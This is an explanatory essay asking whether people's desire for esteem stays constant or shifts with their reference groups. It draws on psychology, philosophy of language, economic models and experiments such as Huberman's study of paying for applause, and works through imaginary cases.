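# Is the Human Desire for Esteem Stable, or Tied to Particular Reference Groups?

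## What esteem, status, fame and reference groups are

Esteem is a favourable evaluation of a person by others, for qualities or conduct that they value. Most people want esteem, but the people they want it from differ between work and home and change over a lifetime. It is therefore not obvious whether the wish for esteem is one lasting desire or several different ones.

Ruth, an imaginary woman, wants her school netball team to admire her when she is fifteen, and she drops the clarinet because they laugh at it. At twenty she wants the admiration of the four people who edit the student newspaper, none of whom cares about netball. At thirty-five she works in a hospital laboratory and cares about the opinions of two senior colleagues who catch everybody else's mistakes. By then she would struggle to remember the editors' surnames. Has Ruth wanted one thing from different people for twenty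 years, or three things in turn? If it was one thing, she lost little by leaving the netball team once the editors took its place. If it was three, a friend who told her at eighteen that she would soon find new people to impress was offering her a substitute for what she wanted.

In *The Inner Ring*, a lecture to London students, the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1944) described lives much like hers. He said that every school, college, hospital and business has an unofficial circle of people who matter, and that the wish to be inside the local one is among "the great permanent mainsprings of human action". He offered no data and appealed only to his listeners' memories of their schooldays. Wanting to be inside a circle is also not quite the same as wanting its members to think well of you, since a person can get in by being useful or discreet. Still, his claim addresses both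 parts of the puzzle, because he describes a lasting wish whose target keeps changing.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James wrote that people have an inborn propensity to get themselves noticed favourably. But he also thought a man has as many "social selves" as there are groups whose opinion he cares about, and shows each group a different one. He gives the example of a boy who is demure in front of his parents but swears like a pirate among his friends.

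### Esteem and the words near it

Status is standing within a group. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, the psychologists Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone because that person seems able to help them reach their own goals. People can esteem someone without deferring to him. A conscientious hospital porter, for example, may have the esteem of everyone on the ward but little status, because nobody asks him which patient to treat first.

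A person's status is always relative to a particular group. Anderson and colleagues point out that a woman may have high status at work and low status in her family because the two groups value different things. Status also depends on how competent a person appears, so someone who is confident but incompetent can have considerable status until others notice. It differs from affection, since people can treasure a friend without looking up to her. It also differs from money. In one university research group that a sociologist studied in the 1950s, status depended on technical skill, not income.

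Researchers often divide the ways of rising in a group into prestige and dominance. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White made the distinction that most later work follows, and *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* restates it. People gain prestige through skill or knowledge, and others willingly defer to them to stay close and learn. Dominance comes from fear of violence or of losing something the dominant person controls. Some authors use "status" for rank of any kind, including both prestige and dominance. Under the narrower definition that Anderson and colleagues use, only prestige counts as status, because deference under threat isn't voluntary.

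A boss whose staff stay late and laugh at his jokes out of fear, but criticise him in the car park, has dominance without prestige. If he wants esteem, he isn't getting it. According to *Rebels with a cause?*, a study of how breaking norms affects a person's influence, dominant people tend to be disliked, and others are slow to grant them influence voluntarily. But people warm to dominant leaders when the economy is uncertain or when their group is competing with another, so the same person can be both feared and willingly deferred to. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* treats dominance and prestige as distinct and largely independent routes to status, so one person could take both.

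Prestige also differs from merit. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* reports an experiment in which prestige was a good guide to participants' skill as long as people had reasonable information about how well others were doing. Where that information was poor, the link was much weaker, and several low-skill participants gained significant prestige. The study of naturally occurring groups found no relation between people's place in the hierarchy and their knowledge of the task. So gaining prestige may require different things from becoming good at something, and the difference is likely to be greatest where an audience cannot easily check how skilled someone is.

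Fame is esteem at a distance: a great many people know of someone and regard them favourably, and most of them have never met the person. A television chef whose viewers adore him and whose own kitchen staff think him a fraud has fame without status among his colleagues. The reverse is common in specialised work, where thirty people in the world may revere a mathematician of whom nobody else has heard. (James spoke of fame "good or bad", but bad fame is better called notoriety.)

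Honour is narrower. James took it to be a man's image in the eyes of his own "set", which judges him by requirements it may not apply to anyone else. An ordinary citizen may leave a city when cholera arrives, but a priest or doctor who left would be dishonoured in his own eyes and his colleagues'. A gambler's honour requires him to pay his gambling debts, even if he pays no others. Unlike status, honour is mostly something a person either keeps or loses. A private soldier who stands his ground keeps all his honour, even though he is at the bottom of the army's hierarchy.

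Self-esteem, finally, is a person's evaluation of themselves. James wrote it as a fraction:

Self-esteem = success / pretensions

"Pretensions" here are whatever a person has staked themselves on being. James had staked himself on psychology, so he was mortified when others knew more of it than he did, but his ignorance of Greek didn't bother him. His best example is the man who is ashamed to death because he is only the second-best oarsman in the world. He may have the esteem of an entire country and almost no self-esteem, while a weak man who never tried to row feels fine, though anyone could beat him. The fraction has no units and nobody could calculate with it, but it shows that a person can raise their self-esteem by succeeding more or by claiming less, and that claiming less doesn't require anyone else to change their opinion.

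### Reference groups, audiences and comparison groups

All of these words except self-esteem refer to other people, but none specifies which people. Social scientists call a group a "reference group" when a person uses it as a source of standards, a basis for comparison, or both. The American social psychologist Herbert Hyman coined the term during his dissertation research, which he published in 1942 as *The Psychology of Status*. The idea spread only after the sociologists Robert Merton and Alice Kitt treated it systematically in 1950.

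Hyman wanted to know how people judge their own standing, and he concluded that a researcher cannot infer from someone's job or income whom they compare themselves with, and has to ask. This explained some odd findings, such as relatively well-placed soldiers who felt unfairly treated because they compared themselves with soldiers who were even better off. Over half of Hyman's original subjects gave evidence of comparing themselves with particular individuals rather than with a group, which he complained later researchers had almost forgotten. This bears on Ruth, whose audience in the laboratory is two people rather than the whole laboratory.

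In 1952 the psychologist Harold Kelley distinguished between normative reference groups, from which people take norms, attitudes and values, and comparative reference groups, against which they measure how well they are doing. *Reference Groups*, an encyclopaedia entry, notes that one group can be both, and that the norms a person takes from a group may determine whom they compare themselves with. Some of Hyman's interviewees, for example, claimed to make no comparisons at all because they disapproved of doing so on ideological grounds.

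People tend to compare themselves with groups not too far from their own level. The entry gives the example of the Amba of east Africa, who would work for Europeans for much lower pay than they asked of employers from another tribe. The Amba explained that Europeans were already so rich that a little more wealth didn't change their relative standing, whereas a neighbouring tribe was close enough for its gains to matter.

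Being the group whose approval someone wants is different from both of Kelley's functions. *Reference Groups and Role Models* (Flynn, 2021) lists "audience groups" as a third type alongside normative and comparison groups. A person's audience group is the people whose opinion of them they care about, while their comparison group is the people they measure their own standing against.

Ruth's laboratory has both a comparison group and an audience. She compares her error rate with those of three technicians who joined in the same month, and she wants the good opinion of two senior colleagues. If the technicians left, she would still want the seniors' good opinion but would have nobody to measure herself against. She could still judge her work against the technicians' if the seniors retired, though nobody whose notice she wanted would be left there. An audience can also be different from a source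 of standards. A farmer may take his methods from agronomists because they know more than he does, without caring what they think of him.

In *The Reference Group Reconsidered*, the sociologist Manford Kuhn (1964) thought that researchers had been careless with the concept of a reference group. Hyman had assumed that people judge themselves by groups they identify with psychologically, whether or not they formally belong. But in the surveys that made the concept popular, researchers asked soldiers to compare themselves with categories the researchers had supplied, such as raw recruits. A soldier can answer such a question without ever having thought about raw recruits before. Kuhn argued that if a man constantly remembers that he is a second lieutenant, it is because the people he actually talks to think of him as one, not because second lieutenants everywhere embrace him. Kuhn proposed renaming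 the survey concept the "reference category" and separately studying the "orientational others" to whom a person is most deeply committed.

The new names did not replace the old one, but his objection seems right, and it limits what much of the evidence can prove. A study may show that people start comparing themselves with new colleagues after changing jobs, but that does not show they have stopped caring what their old colleagues think.

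### Drives, desires and what "stable" could mean

Whether Ruth wanted one thing or three also depends on what "want" means. A drive, such as hunger, is an inborn push that makes a whole class of things rewarding, whether or not the person has ever named it. A desire has a particular content, such as eating the noodles from the shop downstairs. A preference ranks one option above another, such as noodles over soup.

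The inborn propensity to be noticed favourably that James describes would be a drive in this sense. Ruth's wish that the editors admire her article is a desire. Her preferences show when pleasing one audience means displeasing another, as in James's example of making an enemy of the person in front of you to win friends in a circle you value more.

A drive can stay the same while the desires that express it change completely. So an innate need for esteem doesn't imply that Ruth still wants to impress the editors, and her changes of audience don't prove that she has no lasting need for esteem.

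"Stable" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the desire stays equally strong, so that Ruth at thirty-five would give up as many free evenings for her seniors' good opinion as she once did for the netball team's. It might mean that the desire keeps the same object, so that she still wants those same girls to admire her. Or it might mean that she keeps the same rule for choosing whose esteem she wants, such as "the people who are best at what I am trying to do", while the people who fit the rule change.

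Any of these can hold while the others fail. A son may care about his father's opinion all his life, but a little less every year, so the object stays the same while the strength falls. A student may want her teacher's approval at first because the teacher is in charge, and twenty years later because she thinks he is the best judge of prose she knows. The object is the same, but the rule has changed. The people in Lewis's lecture want to enter whichever ring they are outside, and once it admits them, they lose interest and look for another. Their rule is constant, but it makes the object keep changing.

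How stable a person's desire for esteem looks depends on how one describes its object. Ruth wanted the same thing at fifteen and at twenty if she wanted the esteem of her peers, but not if she wanted the esteem of seven particular girls. The description must fit some fact about Ruth, such as whether the girls' opinion would still affect her if she met them again at forty.

The other difficulty is that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a rule to fit any sequence of audiences. "Whoever she happens to care about" fits all of them but explains nothing. A rule is useful only if it rules something out. Suppose that the hospital replaces Ruth's two seniors with two friendly but incompetent people. If her rule was to seek the esteem of whichever group she belongs to, she should soon mind what the newcomers think of her, but if it was to seek the esteem of people whose judgement she respects, she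 should not. The main rival interpretations of the desire for esteem give different answers in cases like this.

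## Three readings of the desire for esteem

On the fixed-group reading, a person wants the esteem of a particular group and goes on wanting it after leaving. Ruth at thirty-five would still care what the seven netball players thought of her, even if she hadn't seen them for fifteen years. On the current-group reading, she wants the esteem of whichever group she belongs to at the time, so the netball players stopped mattering to her when she left the group. On the admired-judge reading, she wants the esteem of people whose judgement she respects. The players mattered to her at fifteen because she thought they knew what was worth doing, and stopped mattering when she no longer thought so.

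The sentence "Ruth wants her friends to admire her" could be true on any of these readings. Philosophers of language have worked on this kind of ambiguity since the 1950s, and their distinctions help show where the readings differ.

### Particular people and people who fit a description

Philosophers call a desire for a particular thing *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and a desire for whatever fits a description *de dicto* ("about what is said"). W. V. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I want a sloop". The speaker may have a certain sloop in mind, or he may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis expects his cat Bruce when he hears the patter of little feet at home, but in another house he might expect a cat and no particular cat.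 Similarly, he could want Bruce, or just want a cat.

The difference matters when somebody offers a replacement. If Bruce runs away and a neighbour brings a kitten, that helps if the owner wanted a cat, but not if he wanted Bruce in particular. On the fixed-group reading, Ruth wants the esteem of the netball team in particular, so the newspaper editors' esteem could not replace it. On the current-group and admired-judge readings, she wants the esteem of people who fit a description, so the editors' esteem would satisfy her desire as well as the team's did, provided the editors fitted that description.

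People can also fail to notice that someone fits the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a thirsty person who thinks H2O is a kind of rat poison, and so may want some water but not some H2O. Suppose a student longs for the good opinion of the person who wrote her favourite textbook. A shabby man in the next seat compliments her on a question, and she barely thanks him. If he wrote the textbook, she has got what she wanted without knowing it. An observer who saw only her indifference would misjudge her desire.

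A group can outlast its members, which complicates the fixed-group reading. A man who wants his old college to hang his portrait forty years after he left wants the esteem of the institution, though he may never have met its present fellows. Ruth's attachment, if she has one, is to seven people, and the approval of the school's current netball team would mean nothing to her.

### "Here", "now" and "my group"

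The descriptions "the group I belong to" and "the people whose judgement I respect" both contain the word "I". It is an indexical, like "here", "now" and "my", because its reference depends on who is speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains that the philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in such words. An indexical's character is a constant rule, and its content is what the rule picks out on a particular occasion. When Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", the rule for "I" is the same, but Mary is talking about herself and John about himself. Similarly, "here" can refer to the kitchen at breakfast and a train an hour later without changing its character.

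"My group" works the same way. On the current-group reading, Ruth's desire has always had the same character, but its content has changed from the netball team to the editors to her colleagues. The admired-judge reading also gives her desire a constant character, but a different one.

It is less clear what determines whom "my group" refers to. The philosopher John Perry distinguished automatic indexicals such as "tomorrow," which refers to the next day whatever the speaker has in mind, from discretionary ones such as "that," whose reference depends partly on her intentions. If "my group" is automatic, Ruth's employer can change her audience by moving her to another department. If it depends on whom she counts as hers, her old department might remain her group for months after the move, and it would be hard to tell the current-group reading from the fixed-group one. The group's size is also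 uncertain. Kaplan thought the extent of "here" depends on the speaker's intentions, so it can mean this room or this city. "My group" could likewise mean the people at the two nearest benches, the laboratory or the whole profession.

Kaplan also invented the term "dthat", which refers to the object a description picks out but leaves the description out of the content. If Fido is the dog the speaker sees, the content of "dthat [the dog I see now]" is Fido. A fixed-group desire could begin the same way. When Ruth is fifteen, "the girls I have lunch with" picks out seven girls, and her desire for esteem stays with those girls wherever she has lunch. On both the fixed-group and current-group readings, Ruth at fifteen wants the esteem of the same seven girls, so no study of her at that age could tell the readings apart, and a researcher would have to wait until she left the group.

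### Wanting esteem for oneself

Esteem also has to be for the right person. Ruth wants to be the writer whom the editors admire for the best article in the issue, not merely for them to admire whoever wrote it. *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner 2009) describes a man who looks into a mirror without realising it is a mirror, and thinks that the person he sees has an inkspot on his collar. He has a belief about himself without knowing that it is about himself. Ruth could similarly overhear the editors praising an unsigned article, fail to recognise it as hers, and feel only envy.

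David Lewis dealt with such cases by treating the object of a desire as a property that the person wants to have. A snob who wants to live in a better part of town wouldn't be satisfied merely to learn that somebody lives there. Lewis called such attitudes *de se*, or about oneself. On the current-group reading, Ruth wants the property of being esteemed by the group she belongs to. She could want that same property at fifteen and at twenty, although she would need different people's esteem to have it.

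Lewis made a similar point about belief with a madman called Heimson, who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes. Lewis concluded that the two men believe the same thing, though only Hume is right. Lewis wanted the object of an attitude to describe the state of mind that causes behaviour. By that standard, Ruth's desire may not have changed.

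Lewis's account also reveals a gap in the current-group reading. He allowed a person to pick out a thing by its relation to himself, as a god might think of "the mountain I live on top of", but only if exactly one thing stands in that relation to him. A student has a family, a newspaper and three flatmates, all of them in some sense her group, so the current-group reading has to specify which group counts at a given moment or combine them.

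### Priya's guitar and the maths prize

One way to combine audiences is to give each of them a weight, which states how much its opinion counts for the person at a given time:

value of an act = sum over audiences of (audience weight × esteem earned)

Priya, another imaginary person, is fourteen and has time either to practise the guitar or to prepare for a maths prize. Playing the guitar well would earn her 6 units of esteem from her friends and 1 from her teachers. Winning the prize would earn her 1 from her friends and 8 from her teachers. Her friends' opinion has a weight of 0.8 and her teachers' 0.2. By seventeen, her friends have left for another college, she spends most afternoons in the maths room with two teachers, and the weights are reversed.

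| | Esteem from friends | Esteem from teachers | Value at fourteen | Value at seventeen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Maths prize | 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

When Priya is fourteen, the guitar is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0 to her, and the prize 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. At seventeen, the guitar is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and the prize 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6, and she puts the guitar in a cupboard. Only the weights have changed, not anyone's esteem for either activity.

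On the current-group reading, Priya still wants the esteem of her group, as she did at fourteen, but her group has changed. On the admired-judge reading, her desire is also the same, but at fourteen she thought her friends were the best judges of what was worth doing, and now she thinks her teachers are.

On the fixed-group reading, she has acquired a new desire for her teachers' esteem and still has the old desire for her friends' esteem. The old desire need not have weakened, even though its weight fell from 0.8 to 0.2, because the weights are shares that add up to 1. Suppose her friends' opinion mattered to her with a strength of 4 at both ages, while the strength for her teachers' opinion rose from 1 to 16. The shares would go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, as in the table, and she would miss her friends' admiration as much as ever. We can't tell this from her choice between the guitar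 and the prize. We would have to find out what else, such as a Saturday, she would give up for her friends' good opinion.

Priya's choice also doesn't reliably show which audience matters more to her. If she gives her friends' opinion a weight of *w* and her teachers' a weight of 1 − *w*, the guitar is worth 5*w* + 1 and the prize 8 − 7*w*. These are equal when *w* is 7/12, or about 0.58. If *w* fell to 0.55, Priya would switch to maths while still caring more about her friends' opinion than her teachers', because the prize impresses her teachers so much.

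### Constant tastes in changed circumstances

Priya might switch even if the weights don't change. Suppose a far better guitarist joins her school, and her friends are no longer impressed by her playing. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, she will prefer the prize once her friends' esteem for her playing falls below 2.75.

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, wanted to explain all widespread or persistent changes of behaviour in this way. Their title is the proverb that there is no arguing about tastes. They took it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone, whereas people usually take it to mean that tastes are arbitrary. In their view, an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has given up too early and should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including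 costs that don't appear on a price tag.

In Stigler and Becker's account, people ultimately want "commodities" that they produce for themselves by combining the things they buy with their own time and skill. For example, someone who listens to a lot of good music comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker's explanation is that practice has made her better at listening, so each hour yields more appreciation. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it, even though her tastes haven't changed.

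They treated fashion similarly. Hardly anyone now buys a bustle, but the commodity that people once got from bustles was social distinction, and they still want that. Stigler and Becker wrote a person's distinction as

*R* = *D* + *h*

where *D* is the contribution of the social environment and *h* is the contribution of the person's own efforts. Distinction is scarce, so when other people put more effort into theirs, *D* falls, and a person has to raise *h* just to stay level. This is what the better guitarist did to Priya.

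The theory has testable consequences. Fashions should concentrate in things that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon, so there should be more fashion in clothes than in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses. People in rich countries should follow fashion more closely than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are identical.

But *R* is a single number, and the formula doesn't specify in whose eyes a person has distinction. Stigler and Becker wrote only of adopting early what will later be "widely approved". Their theory would explain why Priya gave up the guitar if her friends stopped admiring it. It can't settle whether her teachers' admiration makes up for the loss of her friends', and the three readings differ on this. Someone could accept that the wish for distinction is permanent and still hold any of them.

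### Whether any change could count as constancy

One objection to Stigler and Becker's approach is that it can redescribe any change in desire as constancy by naming a more basic object of desire. This explains no more than the rule "whoever she happens to care about" did for Ruth. Stigler and Becker partly conceded the point. They said their hypothesis could not be proved directly, and they called it "trivial" because it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, though they also called it a demanding challenge. They defended it by arguing that assuming stable tastes yields more useful predictions than assuming changing ones.

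The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave a general method for this kind of redescription. If two people's preferences differ, something must make them differ, and if we count that something as part of what the preferences are about, the preferences become identical. The same method works for one person at two ages. Priya has always preferred guitar at fourteen to maths at fourteen, and maths at seventeen to guitar at seventeen, so her preferences have supposedly not changed.

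Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, showed what is wrong with the recipe. He imagined someone whose preference between comfort and excitement depends on age. The weight she gives comfort is age/100, so it is 0.3 at thirty and 0.7 at seventy. A single formula can include age, but it still describes a different preference for each age. Age is a cause of her preferences, not something she has a preference about. If the formula gives a higher number at seventy than at thirty, it doesn't follow that she likes being old.

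The weights formula can rank Priya's options at a given age, but it doesn't measure whether she gets more of what she wants at one age than at another. Her best option was worth 5.0 at fourteen and 6.6 at seventeen. Halving both of her values at seventeen, to 1.0 for the guitar and 3.3 for the prize, would describe exactly the same preference at that age, but would make her seem worse off than at fourteen instead of better off. The formula therefore can't show that there is one thing she wanted all along.

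Broome's argument is about addiction and comparing different people's wellbeing, but it suggests a test for Priya. He prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's, even when he imagines having the adviser's values, because he does the imagining with values his own position has given him. So the test is to ask Priya at fourteen what she wants for herself at seventeen. A fourteen-year-old could answer in either of two ways. If she has a lasting desire for the esteem of whichever group she belongs to, she should already want the people around her at seventeen to think well of her, whoever they turn out to be, and might keep up her maths in case they value it. If one desire simply replaces another as she gets older, she may think of her future, prize-winning self as a traitor.

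The recipe also works only because it puts no limit on what the description can include. The current-group and admired-judge readings have content as long as a researcher can identify Priya's group, or the people she respects, without looking at whose praise she seeks. Her timetable and the people she has lunch with are evidence of her group, and the people she asks to check a proof are evidence of whose judgement she respects. But if a researcher infers that she respects her friends because she wants their praise, the admired-judge reading will fit anything she does, and the objection succeeds.

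### Where the readings disagree

With membership and respect measured separately, the readings give different answers to three questions about Priya, or anyone else.

| | Fixed-group | Current-group | Admired-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a former group's opinion still matter after she leaves? | Yes | No | Only if she still respects its judgement |
| Is an easily pleased audience an acceptable substitute? | No, because they are the wrong people | Yes, once they are her group | No, because their praise shows little judgement |
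| Does praise from people she doesn't respect have value? | Yes, if they are the original group | Yes, if they belong to her present group | No |

People who leave a group provide the most direct test between the fixed-group and current-group readings, but their reactions can be hard to interpret. A former group's opinion can matter for practical reasons, as when Priya's old friends might tell her new ones an embarrassing story. She may also take a while to stop thinking of them as her friends. The best evidence would come from people who left long ago and whose old group has no contact with their present one. If the old group's contempt still hurts them even though they no longer respect its judgement, that would be evidence against both the current-group and admired-judge readings.

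The three readings differ on whether people want to earn esteem with as little effort as possible. Suppose Priya can join a music club whose members applaud everything. On the current-group reading, the club would suit her well, because she would get her group's full esteem for very little practice. On the admired-judge reading, she would turn the club down because its applause is nearly worthless, as many philosophers have held. The members would clap just as loudly if she played badly. On the fixed-group reading, she would also turn it down, but because she wants her old friends' applause, which she would still want if they started applauding everything.

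Praise from people one doesn't respect can be useful, which makes it hard to tell whether one also wants it for its own sake. A singer may welcome a good review from a critic she considers foolish because it sells tickets. An experimenter would therefore want the praise to be private and bring no practical benefit, and to know beforehand what participants think of the person giving it.

People may well give mixed answers, because the three readings can each be partly true of the same person. One can allow for that by letting the weight of an audience depend on all three considerations:

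strength of an audience = *a* × original attachment + *b* × present membership + *c* × respect for its judgement

Attachment here is 1 for the group Priya first attached herself to and 0 for any other, and it never changes. Membership is 1 or 0, and respect runs from 0 to 1. Each audience's weight is its strength divided by the total strength. Suppose that *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is 5. Between fourteen and seventeen, Priya's respect for her friends' judgement falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while her respect for her teachers' rises from 0.4 to 0.8. At fourteen, her friends have a strength of 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 and her teachers 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. At seventeen, when the teachers are her group, her friends have a strength of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and her teachers 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. Her friends' weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and her teachers' rises from 0.2 to 0.8, as before, but *a*, *b* and *c* have stayed the same, and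 in that sense so has her desire for esteem.

Other constants fit almost as well. If *a* is 0 and *b* and *c* are both 5, the weights for her friends and teachers are still 0.8 and 0.2 at fourteen, but 0.1 and 0.9 at seventeen. At each age, she would choose the same activity with either set of constants. To tell the two sets apart, one would have to measure how much her friends' opinion still counts now that they have gone.

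## Whether esteem is wanted for its own sake

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* describe whose esteem Priya wants, but she might want all of it only for what it brings her. Her teachers write her university references, and her friends' parents drive her home. If that is why their opinions matter to her, she really wants a university place and a lift home, and none of the three readings describes anything she wants for its own sake.

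The argument that this is true of everyone has four premises:

1. Esteem brings other goods, such as money, mates, safety and help.
2. People want esteem only because it brings those goods.
3. Someone who wants a thing only as a means stops wanting it when it no longer serves the end, or when something else serves the end better.
4. The people who control the goods differ from one setting to another and change over a life.

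If all four premises are true, a person wants an audience's esteem only as long as that audience controls something she wants, and her stable preference is for the goods. Few people would dispute the first and last premises, and the third is nearly true by the definition of "wanting as a means", though habits may take a while to change. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that people want esteem only for what it brings.

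That claim is easy to confuse with one about evolution. *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (Postlewaite, 1997) compares the desire for rank to the taste for sweet food. That taste probably evolved because eating more sweet food helped people survive when food was scarce, but someone eating cake isn't trying to survive. High-ranking apes get more food and more chances to mate, so our ancestors may have evolved a taste for rank in the same way. If they did, people now want rank for its own sake, even though the desire evolved because rank brought food and mates.

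### The evidence that status is a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether the desire for status is a "fundamental" motive, using four criteria. Satisfying the motive must affect people's long-term wellbeing and health, not only their mood. The motive must also drive a wide range of behaviour, must not derive from another motive, and must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They concluded that the desire for status meets all four.

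Most of the evidence on wellbeing is correlational. In studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people whose status was one standard deviation above average were about 0.45 standard deviations happier. In another study, researchers exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those who had ranked themselves lower in their community were more likely to develop an infection. But researchers didn't assign people their status in any of these studies, and cheerful, healthy people may earn more respect. The links with health remain when researchers control for income, education and habits such as smoking, but poor health could still lower people's status.

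A study of business students came closer to showing cause and effect, because it followed the same people from their course into their first jobs. Those who had more status among their new colleagues than among their classmates became happier, and those who had less became less happy. That fits the current-group reading, since the respect of their old classmates apparently didn't make up for the loss. But a better job may also have brought better pay and more interesting work. In an experiment, participants reported greater wellbeing after researchers made them feel high in status by asking them to imagine meeting someone whom others respected very little. However, a change in how people feel just after such an exercise can't show an effect on long-term wellbeing, which the criterion requires.

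In one experiment, researchers asked some participants to imagine starting a job in which they could rise through the company, and others to imagine losing a concert ticket and finding it again. Those who had imagined the job were more likely to choose environmentally friendly products over more luxurious ones. In a similar experiment, participants who had imagined the job rated themselves more highly on skills that business values, but not on athletic or artistic ability. So people seem to adapt their pursuit of status to what their audience admires. But promotion usually brings a pay rise, so neither experiment shows that participants wanted status for its own sake.

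The most relevant criterion is that the motive must not derive from another. Anderson and colleagues mainly tested whether the desire for status derives from the need to belong, not whether it derives from the desire for money, mates or safety. They expect people to want status partly because it brings rewards, including better access to scarce resources. Someone who thinks people want esteem only as a means could agree with that. People in many cultures want money and go to great lengths to get it, but most of them want it for what it buys.

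### Paying for applause

A more direct test is to offer people a mark of status that brings them nothing else and see whether they will pay for it. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler did this with a two-stage game in *Status as a Valued Resource*, first circulated in 1999 and published in 2004.

The players were in groups of four, and each had 30 cards. In the first stage, each player chose how many cards to spend. The experimenter mixed the group's spent cards, drew one, and let its owner into the second stage. There the experimenter mixed the winner's unspent cards with enough blank ones to make 30 and drew again, and the player won $20 if the card was hers. Spending more cards therefore improved a player's chance of reaching the lottery but reduced her chance of winning it. If she spent *x* cards and the other three spent *Y* between them, her expected winnings were

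$20 × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) × (30 − *x*)/30

If all four players cared only about money and each expected the others to play as well as possible, each would spend about 12.9 cards.

In the status version, the experimenter told players at the start that the first-stage winner would be announced publicly, and encouraged the others to congratulate him or her. In a later version of the paper, which New Tech Post's *HP Labs* (2010) quotes, the winner also got a small "Winner" tag. Nothing else differed between the two games.

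At the University of Pennsylvania, 44 undergraduates played without the announcement and spent 16.09 cards on average, while the 36 who played with it spent 17.72. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the extra spending cost players little. If one player raised her spending from 16.09 to 17.72 while the other three stayed at 16.09, her expected winnings would fall from about $2.32 to $2.20.

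The whole increase came from the men, who spent 16.68 cards without the announcement and 19.70 with it. The women spent 15.31 without it and 15.25 with it. Three of the five men who won the first stage said it was nice to get applause, while one of the four women who won said she was a bit embarrassed. Huberman and colleagues couldn't tell whether women cared less about status or responded differently to this way of marking it.

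They later ran the experiment in Hong Kong, Turkey and Germany. According to the abstract, which Subrealism's *status as a valued resource?* (2010) reproduces, players in all four places gave up money for status, and the amount corresponded to the local score on Hofstede's power distance index, which measures how far people accept inequalities of power. Four places are too few to show that attitudes to power explain the difference, but the result suggests that the desire is widespread and varies in strength.

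If the applause brought the players nothing but status, the experiment is good evidence that people want status partly for its own sake. Huberman and colleagues point out that the players dispersed afterwards. Still, students at the same university may meet again, and people who have learned that recognition usually brings benefits may keep seeking it out of habit.

It is less clear that the players were paying for esteem. The experimenter drew the winner at random, so winning showed no skill, and the others congratulated the winner because the experimenter had encouraged them to. Someone who wanted only the esteem of good judges should have found this applause worthless. The men's three extra cards therefore suggest that at least some people have a desire for recognition that the admired-judge reading can't explain.

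*Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* reports an experiment in which performance did matter. Participants earned a flat wage, so they gained no money by doing better than others. They still worked harder when they learned how they ranked, and some paid to sabotage other people's work or to inflate their own results. Those who inflated their results couldn't learn from them that they were good at the task, so they seem to have wanted the higher position itself. What an audience can infer also matters. In an experiment by Clingingsmith, making people's purchases visible greatly increased demand when income was linked to status, but not otherwise.

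### Rank and the things money can't buy

Economists can explain a concern for rank without assuming that anyone wants rank for itself. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite did this in 1992 with a model that *Social Norms and Preferences* (Postlewaite 2010) restates. People in the model care only about what they and their children consume. But spouses share what they have, so everyone would like a rich spouse, and there is no market in which to buy one. If the richest women marry the richest men, a man's marriage prospects depend on how his wealth compares with other men's, so parents act as if they cared about their son's rank.

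In the simplest version, all fathers have the same wealth *W*, and each chooses a bequest *b* to maximise

*u*(*W* − *b*) + β[*u*(*Ab*) + *F*(*b*)]

Here *u* is the satisfaction a person gets from consumption, *A* is the factor by which the bequest grows, and β is the weight a father gives to his son's welfare. The son's rank, *F*(*b*), is the proportion of sons who inherit *b* or less. It also equals the wealth of the woman he will marry, because the women's wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rank appears in the formula only because it determines what the son will consume.

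Suppose that *W* is 10, satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, and β is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. If bequests didn't affect marriage, every father would leave 5. If they do affect it, the fathers can't all leave the same amount, because any of them could then put his son ahead of all the others by adding a penny. In the model's solution, bequests range from 5 to about 9, and half of the fathers leave more than 8.1. The fathers all end up equally well off, because those whose sons marry less well consume more themselves. But they would be better off on average if they all left 5 and their sons married at random.

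A different social arrangement could end the concern for rank without changing what anyone ultimately wants. Cole and his colleagues also describe an aristocratic society in which sons inherit their rank regardless of wealth, and the highest-ranked men marry the richest women. A rich woman might be tempted by a richer man of lower rank, but if she married him, their son would fall to the bottom rank and marry badly. In some economies, this prospect is enough to sustain the arrangement, and parents then have no reason to save for the sake of their son's rank.

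Many other things that people want aren't sold on markets. Postlewaite mentions dinner invitations to the White House, the best seats in a church or synagogue, and places on the boards of elite universities, which donations help people get but which have no set price.

The model explains a concern for rank better than a desire for esteem, because a woman in it marries a man for his wealth and needn't think well of him. To extend it to esteem, we would have to assume that people give things like marriage and board seats to those they admire. That is plausible for a seat on a university board, but less so when the seat goes to the largest donor.

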